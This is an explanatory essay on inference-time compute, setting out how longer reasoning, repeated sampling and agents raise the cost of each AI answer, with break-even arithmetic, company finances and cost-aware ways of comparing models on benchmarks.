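# Whether AI gains count as progress when each answer costs more compute

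## What is inference-time compute, and why does it raise the cost of an answer?

Inference-time compute, or test-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. For years developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. Since late 2024 they have also improved them by having the models use more computation on each answer, which researchers call inference scaling. The gains have been large, especially in mathematics and programming. But training is a one-off expense, while the extra computation costs money every time the model is used. Analysts therefore disagree about how much these gains are worth, and whether to count them the same way as improvements that don't change the price of an answer.

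### How models came to reason at length

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. Companies price the use of their models by the token. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), has the model attempt problems and rewards good results.

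A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a similar amount of computation. For any one model, then, the number of tokens is a fair measure of the computation used for an answer.

A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent example, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. The improvement also required more time for each answer. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a puzzle benchmark for AI systems,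 needed 70 hours to test o1 on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o had finished in 30 minutes.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two quantities that grew together, the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) and the compute used for each answer afterwards. A company can multiply its RL budget many times before the total cost of training doubles, because that budget started small. Multiplying the compute used for each answer by the same factor directly raises the cost of serving customers.

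### Three ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is a longer chain of reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before it replies. Users do not see these tokens but pay for them at the same rate as visible text. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model wrote were hidden reasoning. Many models now have an effort setting that steers how much they reason. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 through its set of benchmarks, the model wrote 13.1 million tokens at the lowest of five settings and 143.7 million at the highest, and its score rose from 58 to 66.

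Another way is to run the model several times on the same problem and keep one of the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an open model up to 250 independent attempts at each of a set of real software faults. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt, and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. Here the software's own tests could identify a working fix. Without such a checker, much of the benefit disappears. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But the best of the usual methods for selecting an answer, which include majority voting, chose a correct one for only 40.50% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41% with 10,000.

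Poor selection can also make extra spending harmful. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap reasoning models, comparing a single attempt at each task with several more expensive procedures and counting the dollar cost of every call. In one procedure, the model wrote three answers and then judged which was best. This raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 77% to 87% on 60 mathematics problems, at about three and a half times the cost. On programming problems, the procedure cost about six times as much and lowered the same model's score from 99% to 96%, while the average across all five models fell by 8.6 percentage points. The judging step often returned no usable choice, and when the researchers kept the first available program in those cases, the average loss became a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost.

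The most expensive answers come from agents, models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools. An agent may search files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Each step adds text that the model must take into account in later steps, so the tokens add up. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly in step with the time the task would take a skilled person, with an hour of human work corresponding to millions of tokens. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. About 8% of the institute's narrower hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

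Agents gain so much from a larger budget partly because they can check their own work by running the code or testing the exploit. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

The newest systems combine these methods. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can work on an engineering problem for days and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The amount of compute that models can usefully apply to a task may also be growing. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used on a task during training. With earlier methods, extra compute improved results only up to that maximum.

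### From tokens to dollars

The cost of an answer is the number of tokens times the price per token. At $10 per million tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. If the model first writes 29,000 tokens of reasoning, the total comes to 30,000 tokens, or 30 cents. The price per token is the same, and the user may see a reply of the same length. A factor of 30 is realistic because the reasoning model that Ord examined could make good use of reasoning chains up to 30 times as long as those of its presumed predecessor.

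The price of a token depends on its type. Companies charge less for input, the text a model reads, than for output, the text it writes. They charge even less for input that the system has recently processed and stored, which matters for agents because they reread their own history so often. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output and $0.20 per million of stored input. Thirty million tokens would thus cost $1,200 if they were all output and $6 if they were all stored input. It is therefore hard to estimate the cost of a long agent run from its token count without knowing the mix of types.

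The price per token alone is just as poor a guide, since models differ so much in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the pairings, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more over all the tasks. The cost is hard to predict even for one model on one question, because the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7 in repeated runs.

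A model can also improve by using fewer tokens, which neither its benchmark score nor its listed price shows. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. They also tied on the benchmark index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But Astra generated about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000, and each task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable.

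More attempts don't necessarily cost more in total either, if each attempt is cheap enough. In 2024 Brown and colleagues had a weak, inexpensive model try to fix each of a set of software faults five times. At least one fix worked for 29.6% of the faults, at a total cost of $10.80. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one attempt per fault, solved 26.7% and cost $51. Inference scaling always makes an answer cost more than it would have if the same model, at the same price per token, had done less work.

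### The o1 chart and the logarithmic axis

Many people were introduced to inference scaling by a figure in OpenAI's announcement of o1. One panel plots o1's accuracy on the AIME against the compute used in RL training, and the other plots it against the compute used at the time of answering. In both, accuracy rises steadily with compute, in nearly a straight line.

The horizontal axes are logarithmic. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions: $1 to $2 is as far as $2 to $3. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so $1 to $10 is as far as $10 to $100. A straight line on such a chart has the form

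score = a + b × log₁₀(cost)

where *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in cost adds. To gain *g* more points, one must multiply the cost by 10 to the power *g*/*b*.

Suppose a model scores 40% when it spends one cent per question and *b* is 20. It would reach 60% at ten cents and 80% at a dollar. Both steps add 20 points and look equally long on the chart, but the first costs an extra nine cents per question and the second an extra 90. On an ordinary axis, the line would rise steeply and then flatten. In 2024, ARC Prize summarized the o1 chart as showing that accuracy rises linearly while compute rises exponentially.

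Readers are more used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those showing the number of transistors on a chip, where a straight line means exponential growth in the thing people want. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that steady gains require exponentially more compute. Ord makes this point in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay on how people misread such charts. The same reading applies to the training panel, so training also has diminishing returns of this kind.

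The line cannot stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range of spending, the curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. It can also level off well below a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists scores on a newer and harder version of its index of 38, 43, 47, 50 and 49 for the five effort settings from lowest to highest, with no gain from the last increase in effort.

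We can infer little about a method from a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because simple repetition produces similar lines. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and almost 100% for a thousand. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching the same probabilities takes about ten times as many attempts. A benchmark contains problems of many difficulties, and each tenfold increase in attempts brings more of them within reach. If the difficulties are spread widely enough, the number of problems solved rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, even though the model is only making more attempts.

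Brown and colleagues found such curves in practice, on tasks from school mathematics to software repair. Ord compared them with the o1 chart and noted that they too look quite straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the published chart offered little evidence of it, partly because OpenAI had put no numbers on the compute axis.

The two lines may have the same shape, but they measure different things. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker, whereas OpenAI counted the single answer that o1 gave. In mathematics without a checker, repetition and voting had stalled near 41%. A model that turns more compute into a better single answer has therefore done something that plain repetition cannot.

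Whether a method has improved depends on how the whole curve moves. A shift to the left means every score has become cheaper by the same factor. A steeper slope means each further gain requires a smaller multiplication of cost, and a higher plateau means the method can reach scores that no amount of spending could buy before. In Forethought's essay, Ord ranks the leftward shift lowest because an exponentially growing cost still grows exponentially after being divided by a constant. That ranking is right for judging how far a method can go, but a customer whose bill falls by 90% may rank the shift higher.

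Moving up an unchanged curve is different, because the model and method stay the same and only the amount of compute grows. When a company announces a new model with a higher score, the score may reflect both a better curve and a point on it that uses more compute. Does the higher score count as progress if the company reached it by using more compute for each answer?

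## Why does it matter whether a cost is paid once or with every answer?

Ord discounts the gains from inference scaling mainly on financial grounds. Ord argues that a company pays for inference with every answer, so it can't spread that cost over many answers as it can with the cost of training. Two models with the same score may therefore differ greatly in what they cost to use. How much this matters depends on how many answers people want and what those answers are worth.

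### Why more customers don't help

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training. That comes to $100 per customer with 10 million customers, and $10 with 100 million. The training cost per answer also falls if customers ask more questions or the company sells the model for longer. A one-off cost divided by the number of uses is called an amortized cost, and it can become very small for a popular model.

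A company pays for inference with every answer, so its bill doubles if it has twice as many customers or if each customer asks twice as many questions. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute and compute gets no cheaper, each answer costs 100 times as much, however many the company sells. To keep its margin, the company must charge roughly 100 times as much per answer, and Ord doubts that many customers will pay that. On this view, most companies can afford ten times the inference per answer only after better algorithms and cheaper chips have cut the cost of a token to a tenth.

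In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pretraining to an employee's years of education and inference to time spent on the job. The education helps with every later task, while ten extra hours on a report for one client improve only that report. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* takes the argument further and treats answer quality per dollar as the measure that matters. By that measure, recent benchmark results overstate how fast AI is improving.

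The difference also affects what kind of business AI is. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord likens the older language-model business to software, which is expensive to develop and cheap to supply to each additional customer. Companies in such a business have an incentive to set low prices and win as many customers as they can, and the industry tends to end up with only a handful of companies. Ord suggested in the interview that heavy inference costs may make AI more like hammer manufacturing, where most of the expense is in making each hammer rather than designing it. Smaller companies have a better chance in an industry like that, and more of the profit may go to the suppliers of scarce chips.

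Using more compute per answer also limits how many people a new model can serve at first. A developer can run a new model on the same chips used to train it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that those chips could run millions of copies. Forethought points out in its essay that if each copy needs 100 times the compute, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, lists the same effect.

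### How many answers it takes to break even

Let *F* be the cost of training, *N* the number of answers the model gives before the company retires it, and *c* the inference cost of one answer. Then

cost per answer = F/N + c

As *N* grows, F/N shrinks towards zero while *c* stays the same. Now suppose the company can get the same improvement either by spending an extra ΔF on training or by spending an extra Δc on every answer. More training adds ΔF/N to the cost of an answer, and more inference adds Δc. The two are equal when

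N = ΔF / Δc

If the model will give fewer answers than this, extra inference is cheaper. If it will give more, extra training is cheaper.

A model might cost $100 million to train and one cent per answer to run. The company can improve it by spending $900 million more on training or 9 cents more on each answer. The extra training costs less overall only if the model gives more than 10 billion answers ($900 million divided by $0.09).

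| Answers over the model's lifetime | Cost per answer with more training | Cost per answer with more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.01 | $0.20 |
| 10 billion | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 100 billion | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| 1 trillion | $0.011 | $0.10 |

Only the largest products can reach ten billion answers. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, the company's models reach more than one billion active users. If each user asked one question a day, they would pass ten billion in ten days. A specialised service with 100,000 users would need about 270 years at the same rate.

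Companies also replace their models quickly, which limits *N*. Claude Fable 5.1 was on sale in September 2026, and Anthropic released its successor in November. If every new model needed its own full training run, companies would have to pay for training every few months, but the amount would still not depend on the number of users.

Forethought's essay makes a similar calculation in units of compute. Let *P* be the number of parameters in the model, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Let *D* be the number of tokens in its training text and *I* the number of tokens in an answer. Leaving out the later stages of training,

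total compute ≈ P × D + N × P × I

where the first term is pretraining and the second is answering. Since *P* appears in both, answering overtakes pretraining when N × I exceeds *D*, that is, when the model has written more tokens than it read in training. With the essay's rough figures for a model like GPT-4, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, this happens after 10 billion answers. A model that writes 30,000 tokens per answer would get there after about 330 million. By a common rule of thumb, a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, which would triple both numbers.

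By the same arithmetic, someone who needs the answer to only one question can use less compute by improving it through inference than through pretraining. The model can write trillions of tokens before inference takes about as much compute as pretraining.

### What the companies spend

By October 2025 the major AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve their models than to train them, according to Ord. Anthropic, which applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), had an expense of about $9.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year. This estimate combines the quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, given in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), with a figure from the research firm Sacra, which puts revenue at 1.72 times that expense.

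That sum includes more than the cost of serving customers, and the ratio doesn't separate inference from the rest. Serving customers therefore took at most 58 cents of each dollar they paid.

Customers as a whole have therefore paid well above the inference cost of their answers, while models reason at far greater length than they did in 2024. This is some evidence against the fear that willingness to pay won't keep up with costs. But total revenue doesn't show which customers bought long reasoning, or whether they would pay for another tenfold increase. The ratio had been higher in the previous quarter, at 2.08. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. A company that needs more capacity quickly may pay more for each additional answer, whereas its training cost per answer falls as volume grows.

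Long-term contracts have the opposite effect. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows, because Anthropic must keep paying even if customers leave. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. While a company is paying for idle chips, one more answer adds almost nothing to its costs, so more volume does help. Ord's claim about volume therefore applies to the long run, when a company can match the capacity it rents to the answers it sells.

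### Larger models also cost more to run

Gains from pretraining also increase the compute needed for each answer. Ord acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that a developer who trains with more compute generally makes the model larger, and a larger model does more computation for every token.

The usual way to get the most from a training budget is to increase the parameters and the training text by the same factor, a recipe Forethought's essay takes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so each grows with the square root of the budget. With 100 times the training compute, a developer would use ten times the text and ten times the parameters, so each token would take about ten times the compute.

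The model in the earlier example costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer. With 100 times the pretraining, it costs $10 billion to train and ten cents per answer. With 100 times the inference, it still costs $100 million to train, but each answer costs a dollar. If both improve the model equally, the extra training costs $9.9 billion and saves 90 cents per answer, so it breaks even at 11 billion answers. If the larger model still cost one cent per answer, it would break even at 10 billion.

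So the square-root objection hardly moves the break-even point, but it has a much larger effect on costs beyond that point. When the number of answers is very large, the inference route costs ten times as much per answer as the training route, not 100 times. Ord's contrast still holds, but it is weaker, and customers pay more for better models in either case.

The effect on a company's total spending also depends on how it already uses its compute. If most goes into answering questions, ten times the pretraining raises the total by a factor of about three, according to Forethought's essay, and ten times the inference raises it nearly tenfold. If most goes into training, ten times the pretraining raises the total nearly tenfold, while ten times the inference adds little.

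Developers can also keep down the compute needed for each answer by departing from the recipe, which minimizes training compute alone. In the formula for total compute, the amount of training text *D* appears only in the first term, so more text increases the compute for training but not for answers. A developer who expects billions of questions therefore has reason to train a smaller model on more text than the recipe recommends.

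Suppose a model with half the parameters of a larger one needs three times as much training text to become equally good. Training it takes one and a half times the compute, but each token it writes takes half. If the larger model costs $1 billion to train and 2 cents per answer, the smaller one costs $1.5 billion to train and 1 cent per answer. The smaller model is cheaper overall after 50 billion answers.

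This weakens the square-root objection, since a company can put more of a growing training budget into text and less into parameters. This option is limited because adding text brings diminishing returns, and Forethought's essay reports signs that developers were already short of high-quality text in 2024.

Reinforcement learning doesn't change the number of parameters, so it need not raise the price of each token. But it teaches models to write more tokens, and Ord regards it mainly as a way of making longer reasoning useful. To the extent that this is right, a company pays for the training once, then must pay for extra tokens with every answer to get the benefit.

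### What an answer is worth

In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) asks what inference cost people would be willing to pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or for new life-saving drugs. If an answer is worth millions, it may not matter much that a company has to pay the full cost of producing it.

Extra inference usually buys a better chance of a right answer. If it costs Δc and raises that chance by Δp, it is worth buying when

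value of a right answer > Δc / Δp

assuming that wrong answers are worth nothing and do no harm. Take the imaginary model that scored 40% at one cent per question, 60% at ten cents and 80% at a dollar. Going from one cent to ten costs 9 cents and adds 20 percentage points, so it pays if a right answer is worth more than 45 cents. Going from ten cents to a dollar pays if a right answer is worth more than $4.50.

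Some answers are worth much more than that. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000 at public prices. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The same money would have bought ten million answers at one cent each, but it is a small amount to spend on finding a flaw in a security standard before people rely on it.

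Four days after that report, Willison (2026) described OpenAI's solutions to ten mathematical problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that it had not said how many problems it had spent as much on without solving them. The cost of a solution should include failed attempts. If one attempt in five works and every attempt costs $2,000, each solution costs $10,000 on average.

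OpenAI gave a fuller account of a larger effort that September, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started, and work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens. Including attempts on other problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone comes to $6.5 million. The real cost is unknown because OpenAI used an unreleased model.

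The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) says the problem has no clear practical value. At public prices, the project would have been a bad investment if the goal were to win the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize and says it began the effort partly to evaluate its new model. A famous proof may be worth far more to the company that sells the model than to any buyer of the proof.

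The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, soon provided a test of Brown's own example. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. Anthropic has not published what the compute cost. A 2026 post on the blog Grey Enlightenment argues that the work depended on far more compute than an ordinary customer can buy. The proof's length makes this plausible. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Writing every line once, at ten tokens per line, would take Claude 170 million tokens, which would cost $6,800 at the public output price of Claude Fable 5.2. The search for the proof would add to that. Anthropic had also reported earlier that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked,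 but found a different result along the way.

These cases support Brown's point that an answer can justify spending a very large sum. They are weaker evidence of what customers will pay, because AI companies ran all four projects. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* notes that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. Drugs would be a better test, since a company that finds one can sell it.

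### Answers that people can use again

Nobody has to prove the Riemann hypothesis a second time. When people can reuse an answer, its inference cost behaves like a training cost. If an answer costs *c* to produce and people use it *m* times, the inference cost per use is

c / m

If a program takes $1,000 of inference to write and runs 100,000 times, the inference costs one cent per use, plus the small expense of running the program. In this case, a company can make up the cost of inference in volume because it pays for one answer and uses it many times.

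Mathematics shows how large *m* can be. Williams points to the hundreds of papers and books that explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The proof established all of those conditional results at once. Mathematicians also hope to find ideas in it that they can apply elsewhere, but Williams thinks its length and rough state make it too early to tell whether they will. One result can also reduce the work needed for the next. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof, and that timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced in October.

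More broadly, Tom Cunningham expects much of today's inference cost to be temporary, as he explains in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He reasons that if the same problems keep coming up, a company can store each solution and return it to the next person who asks. It can also use stored solutions to answer similar questions or to train its next model.

How much compute is saved by doing work once depends on how often questions recur. Many people may ask for the same explanation of a tax rule, but an answer about one person's accounts is useful only to that person. Even if a model has learned a general method for such questions, it may still have to read the documents and work through the figures each time. Software falls in between, because a repair to one company's program may be useless to everyone else, but that company may run the repaired program millions of times.

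### How far the argument from value reaches

Most answers people get from a chatbot are neither worth thousands of dollars nor useful to anyone else. According to Brown's slides, a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny. At 100 times that, a query would cost up to a dollar, and few people would pay that much for a slightly better rewording of an email.

Using more compute for each answer can also make users wait longer. *o3 Turns Pro* considers whether to pay ten times as much for o3-pro, a version of OpenAI's o3 model that used more compute per question. The answers were better, but they took fifteen minutes or more to arrive, long enough to interrupt the user's work. Asked whether the extra compute was worth it, the author answers "Sometimes yes. Sometimes no."

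The difference between a subscription and a bill that grows with use also matters to businesses. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that token costs became a recurring problem for companies in the year to autumn 2026. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI tells finance chiefs to ask whether their benefit from AI rises faster than their spending on it, which is close to Ord's question about willingness to pay.

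But a company does not have to spend 100 times as much on every answer. Forethought's essay notes that users can fit the amount of inference to the task, with perhaps 1,000 times the normal amount for a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount for an easy question. Pretraining offers no such choice, since a larger model costs more to run on everything. If a share *s* of answers gets *k* times the usual compute, the average cost rises by a factor of

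1 + s × (k − 1)

With *s* at 1% and *k* at 100, the factor is 1.99, so a company can give one question in a hundred 100 times the compute and only about double its total bill. Because fewer answers get the extra compute, their number may also fall below the break-even point where training becomes cheaper.

What counts as an answer has changed too. Ord's hundredfold increase is alarming if the customer gets a slightly better reply to the same question, but less so if the customer gets a finished piece of work that would have taken a skilled person days. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents' token use grew roughly in step with the time a task would take a person. If the value of the work grows in the same proportion, a task that costs 100 times as much may also be worth 100 times as much, though that doesn't show whether the agent is cheaper than the person.

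The argument from value is therefore strongest for research, software and other long tasks, and for the small share of everyday questions that are hardest. Ord's argument is strongest when many people make small requests. In that case, a company does better to improve the model through training, or to wait for the cost of a given level of ability to fall. That cost falls fast, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out in its objection to Ord.

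### Who can afford the best answers

When training was the main expense, a company had good reason to sell its best model cheaply to everyone. For a time, anyone with $20 a month could use the best AI system in the world. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Ord thinks that era has ended. OpenAI introduced a plan that cost ten times as much and gave access to more inference, so richer customers could now pay for better answers.

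Ord also asked whether expensive plans would be worthwhile for companies. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month, which brings in $20 million. If a fifth of them would pay $200, that plan brings in $40 million, and if a fifth of those would pay $2,000, the next brings in $80 million. Because each price is ten times the last, a plan brings in more than the one below it only if more than one in ten subscribers would move up. If only one in twenty moves up each time, the amounts fall to $10 million and then $5 million, and there is little reason to develop still more expensive models.

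Anthropic's customers already spend very different amounts. Sacra reports that in the year to September 2026, a little over 11,900 large customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. That works out at roughly $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one. These figures show that AI companies depend heavily on buyers who can spend a great deal. But many of the large customers are presumably companies that buy for thousands of employees, so their higher spending isn't evidence that anyone gets better answers.

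The gap is easier to see in how AI companies use their own models. According to ITPro, some OpenAI researchers use $7,000 of tokens a day, about 1,000 times the daily cost of a $200 monthly plan. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents on an open-source project and used $1.3 million of tokens in a month, which OpenAI paid for (The Next Web, *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*). An outside programmer might have access to the same model but be unable to afford to work this way.

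Ord worries more about such internal use than about rich customers. A company, or its home country's government, could spend a million times the normal amount on a few questions it considered important. It might then have abilities that nobody else could buy or even knew about.

Free models do less to close the gap than they once did. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download them without paying for the training, but users still have to pay for inference. Free weights therefore save users most of the total cost if training accounts for 99% of it, but very little if training accounts for 1%.

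Reusing answers reduces the inequality in some fields but not in others. Anyone could read a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whoever paid for it. But Grey Enlightenment is concerned that mathematicians may spend years on a problem only for a company with vastly more compute to solve it first. People whose questions are private, such as patients with a rare disease or defendants in a lawsuit, can't count on a richer person to pay for their answer and publish it.

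## How can models be compared when they spend different amounts?

A benchmark score depends on how good a model is and on how much it spends per task. To separate the two, researchers measure the score at several levels of spending. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes each model by a function s(x), the score it reaches when it spends x. Spending can mean dollars, tokens or hours. The score can be the share of tasks solved, the chance of solving a particular task, or an open-ended measure such as how much faster the model makes a program run. AISI calls the graph of this function a capability curve.

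Which of two models is better can depend on the budget. Suppose model A scores 60% when it spends $1 per task and 62% when it spends $100, while model B scores 50% at $1 and 80% at $100. If both scores follow straight lines on a logarithmic cost axis, each tenfold increase in spending adds one point for A and 15 for B, so B overtakes A at about $5 per task.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Most people still want a single number for each model. METR describes five ways to get one from the curve, not counting measures that compare a model with a human worker.

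The usual method is to give all models the same budget and compare their scores, so a higher score means that a model does more with the same money. But the choice of budget decides the winner in the example, and it can also change how fast the whole field seems to improve. AISI measured about 60% steeper progress on hacking tasks with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A tight budget has the practical advantage that it can keep a test hard enough to tell strong models apart.

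Testers can also keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. The score at this plateau measures how far a model can get when cost is no obstacle, but it exists only if the curve flattens within a range the testers can afford. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, used a simple rule to decide. They calculated the rate of improvement over the last doubling of the budget,

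g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

and treated the curve as flat if *g* was below one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points.

By this rule, HealthBench scores level off early. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks at a computer's command line, all six models tested were still improving at 10 million tokens. The last 2.7 million tokens added only 1.3 points on average, which would look flat on a linear axis, but they increased the budget by just over a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points.

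A model's performance may plateau because the testers capped the number of steps or gave it too few chances to correct itself, rather than because it reached its limit. Two models can also plateau for opposite reasons. McFadyen and colleagues think that, in a long simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while the much newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

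A buyer who already knows what quality they need may care more about cost at a fixed score, the least money a model needs to reach that score. A reaches 60% for $1 per task, and B for about $4.60. But B reaches 70% for about $22, while A would need $10 billion if its line stayed straight.

This measure shows progress that scores alone don't show. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4 points higher, but at about a seventh of the cost.

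The falling cost of doing what older models did is only part of progress, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved more in other ways. Compared with their predecessors, newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, and on five they were more reliable on the tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four. The tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be hard and need more tokens, but the result was similar when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve. When a model solves something that its predecessors couldn't solve at any price, comparing costs at a fixed score gives no useful ratio, because the older cost is infinite.

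A model's returns to spending are the slope of its curve, which shows how much performance it gains from extra compute. A gains one point for each tenfold increase in spending, and B gains 15. For an open-ended score such as program speed, elasticity may be a better measure. It is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending, so if the score doubles when spending rises tenfold, the elasticity is about 0.3.

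The slope doesn't measure the height of the curve. A model that rose from 5% to 35% between $1 and $100 would have the same slope as B but score 45 points lower at both budgets. A model that already scores 97% at $1 can gain at most 3 points, so its slope will be small.

The last of METR's five measures is the score net of cost. It starts from a utility function U(s, x), which expresses how much a particular buyer values a score of *s* obtained at a cost of *x*. Each model spends whatever amount suits the buyer best. Its adjusted score ŝ is the score that would be equally valuable if it were free:

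U(ŝ, 0) = the highest value of U(s(x), x) over all x

Suppose a solved task is worth $100, failures do no harm, and the only budgets are $1 and $100. Model A at $1 yields 0.6 × $100 − $1 = $59, the same value as solving 59% of tasks for free. Model B yields $49 at $1 and loses $20 at $100, so A is the better choice. If a solved task is worth $1,000, the best results are $599 with A and $700 with B, equivalent to solving 59.9% and 70% of tasks for free, so B is better. The ranking changes when a solved task is worth $495, because the 20 percentage points B gains over A by spending $100 instead of $1 are then worth exactly the extra $99.

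This comes closest of the five to what a customer wants to know, but the answer holds only for customers who value the result in the same way. The answer also depends on estimating that value correctly. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, whereas the calculation above gives every percentage point the same value.

### The cost of a correct answer

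If failures are easy to spot, a user can simply try again until an attempt works. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate what one correct answer costs in that case:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $5. A model that costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time needs 20, so a correct answer costs $10.

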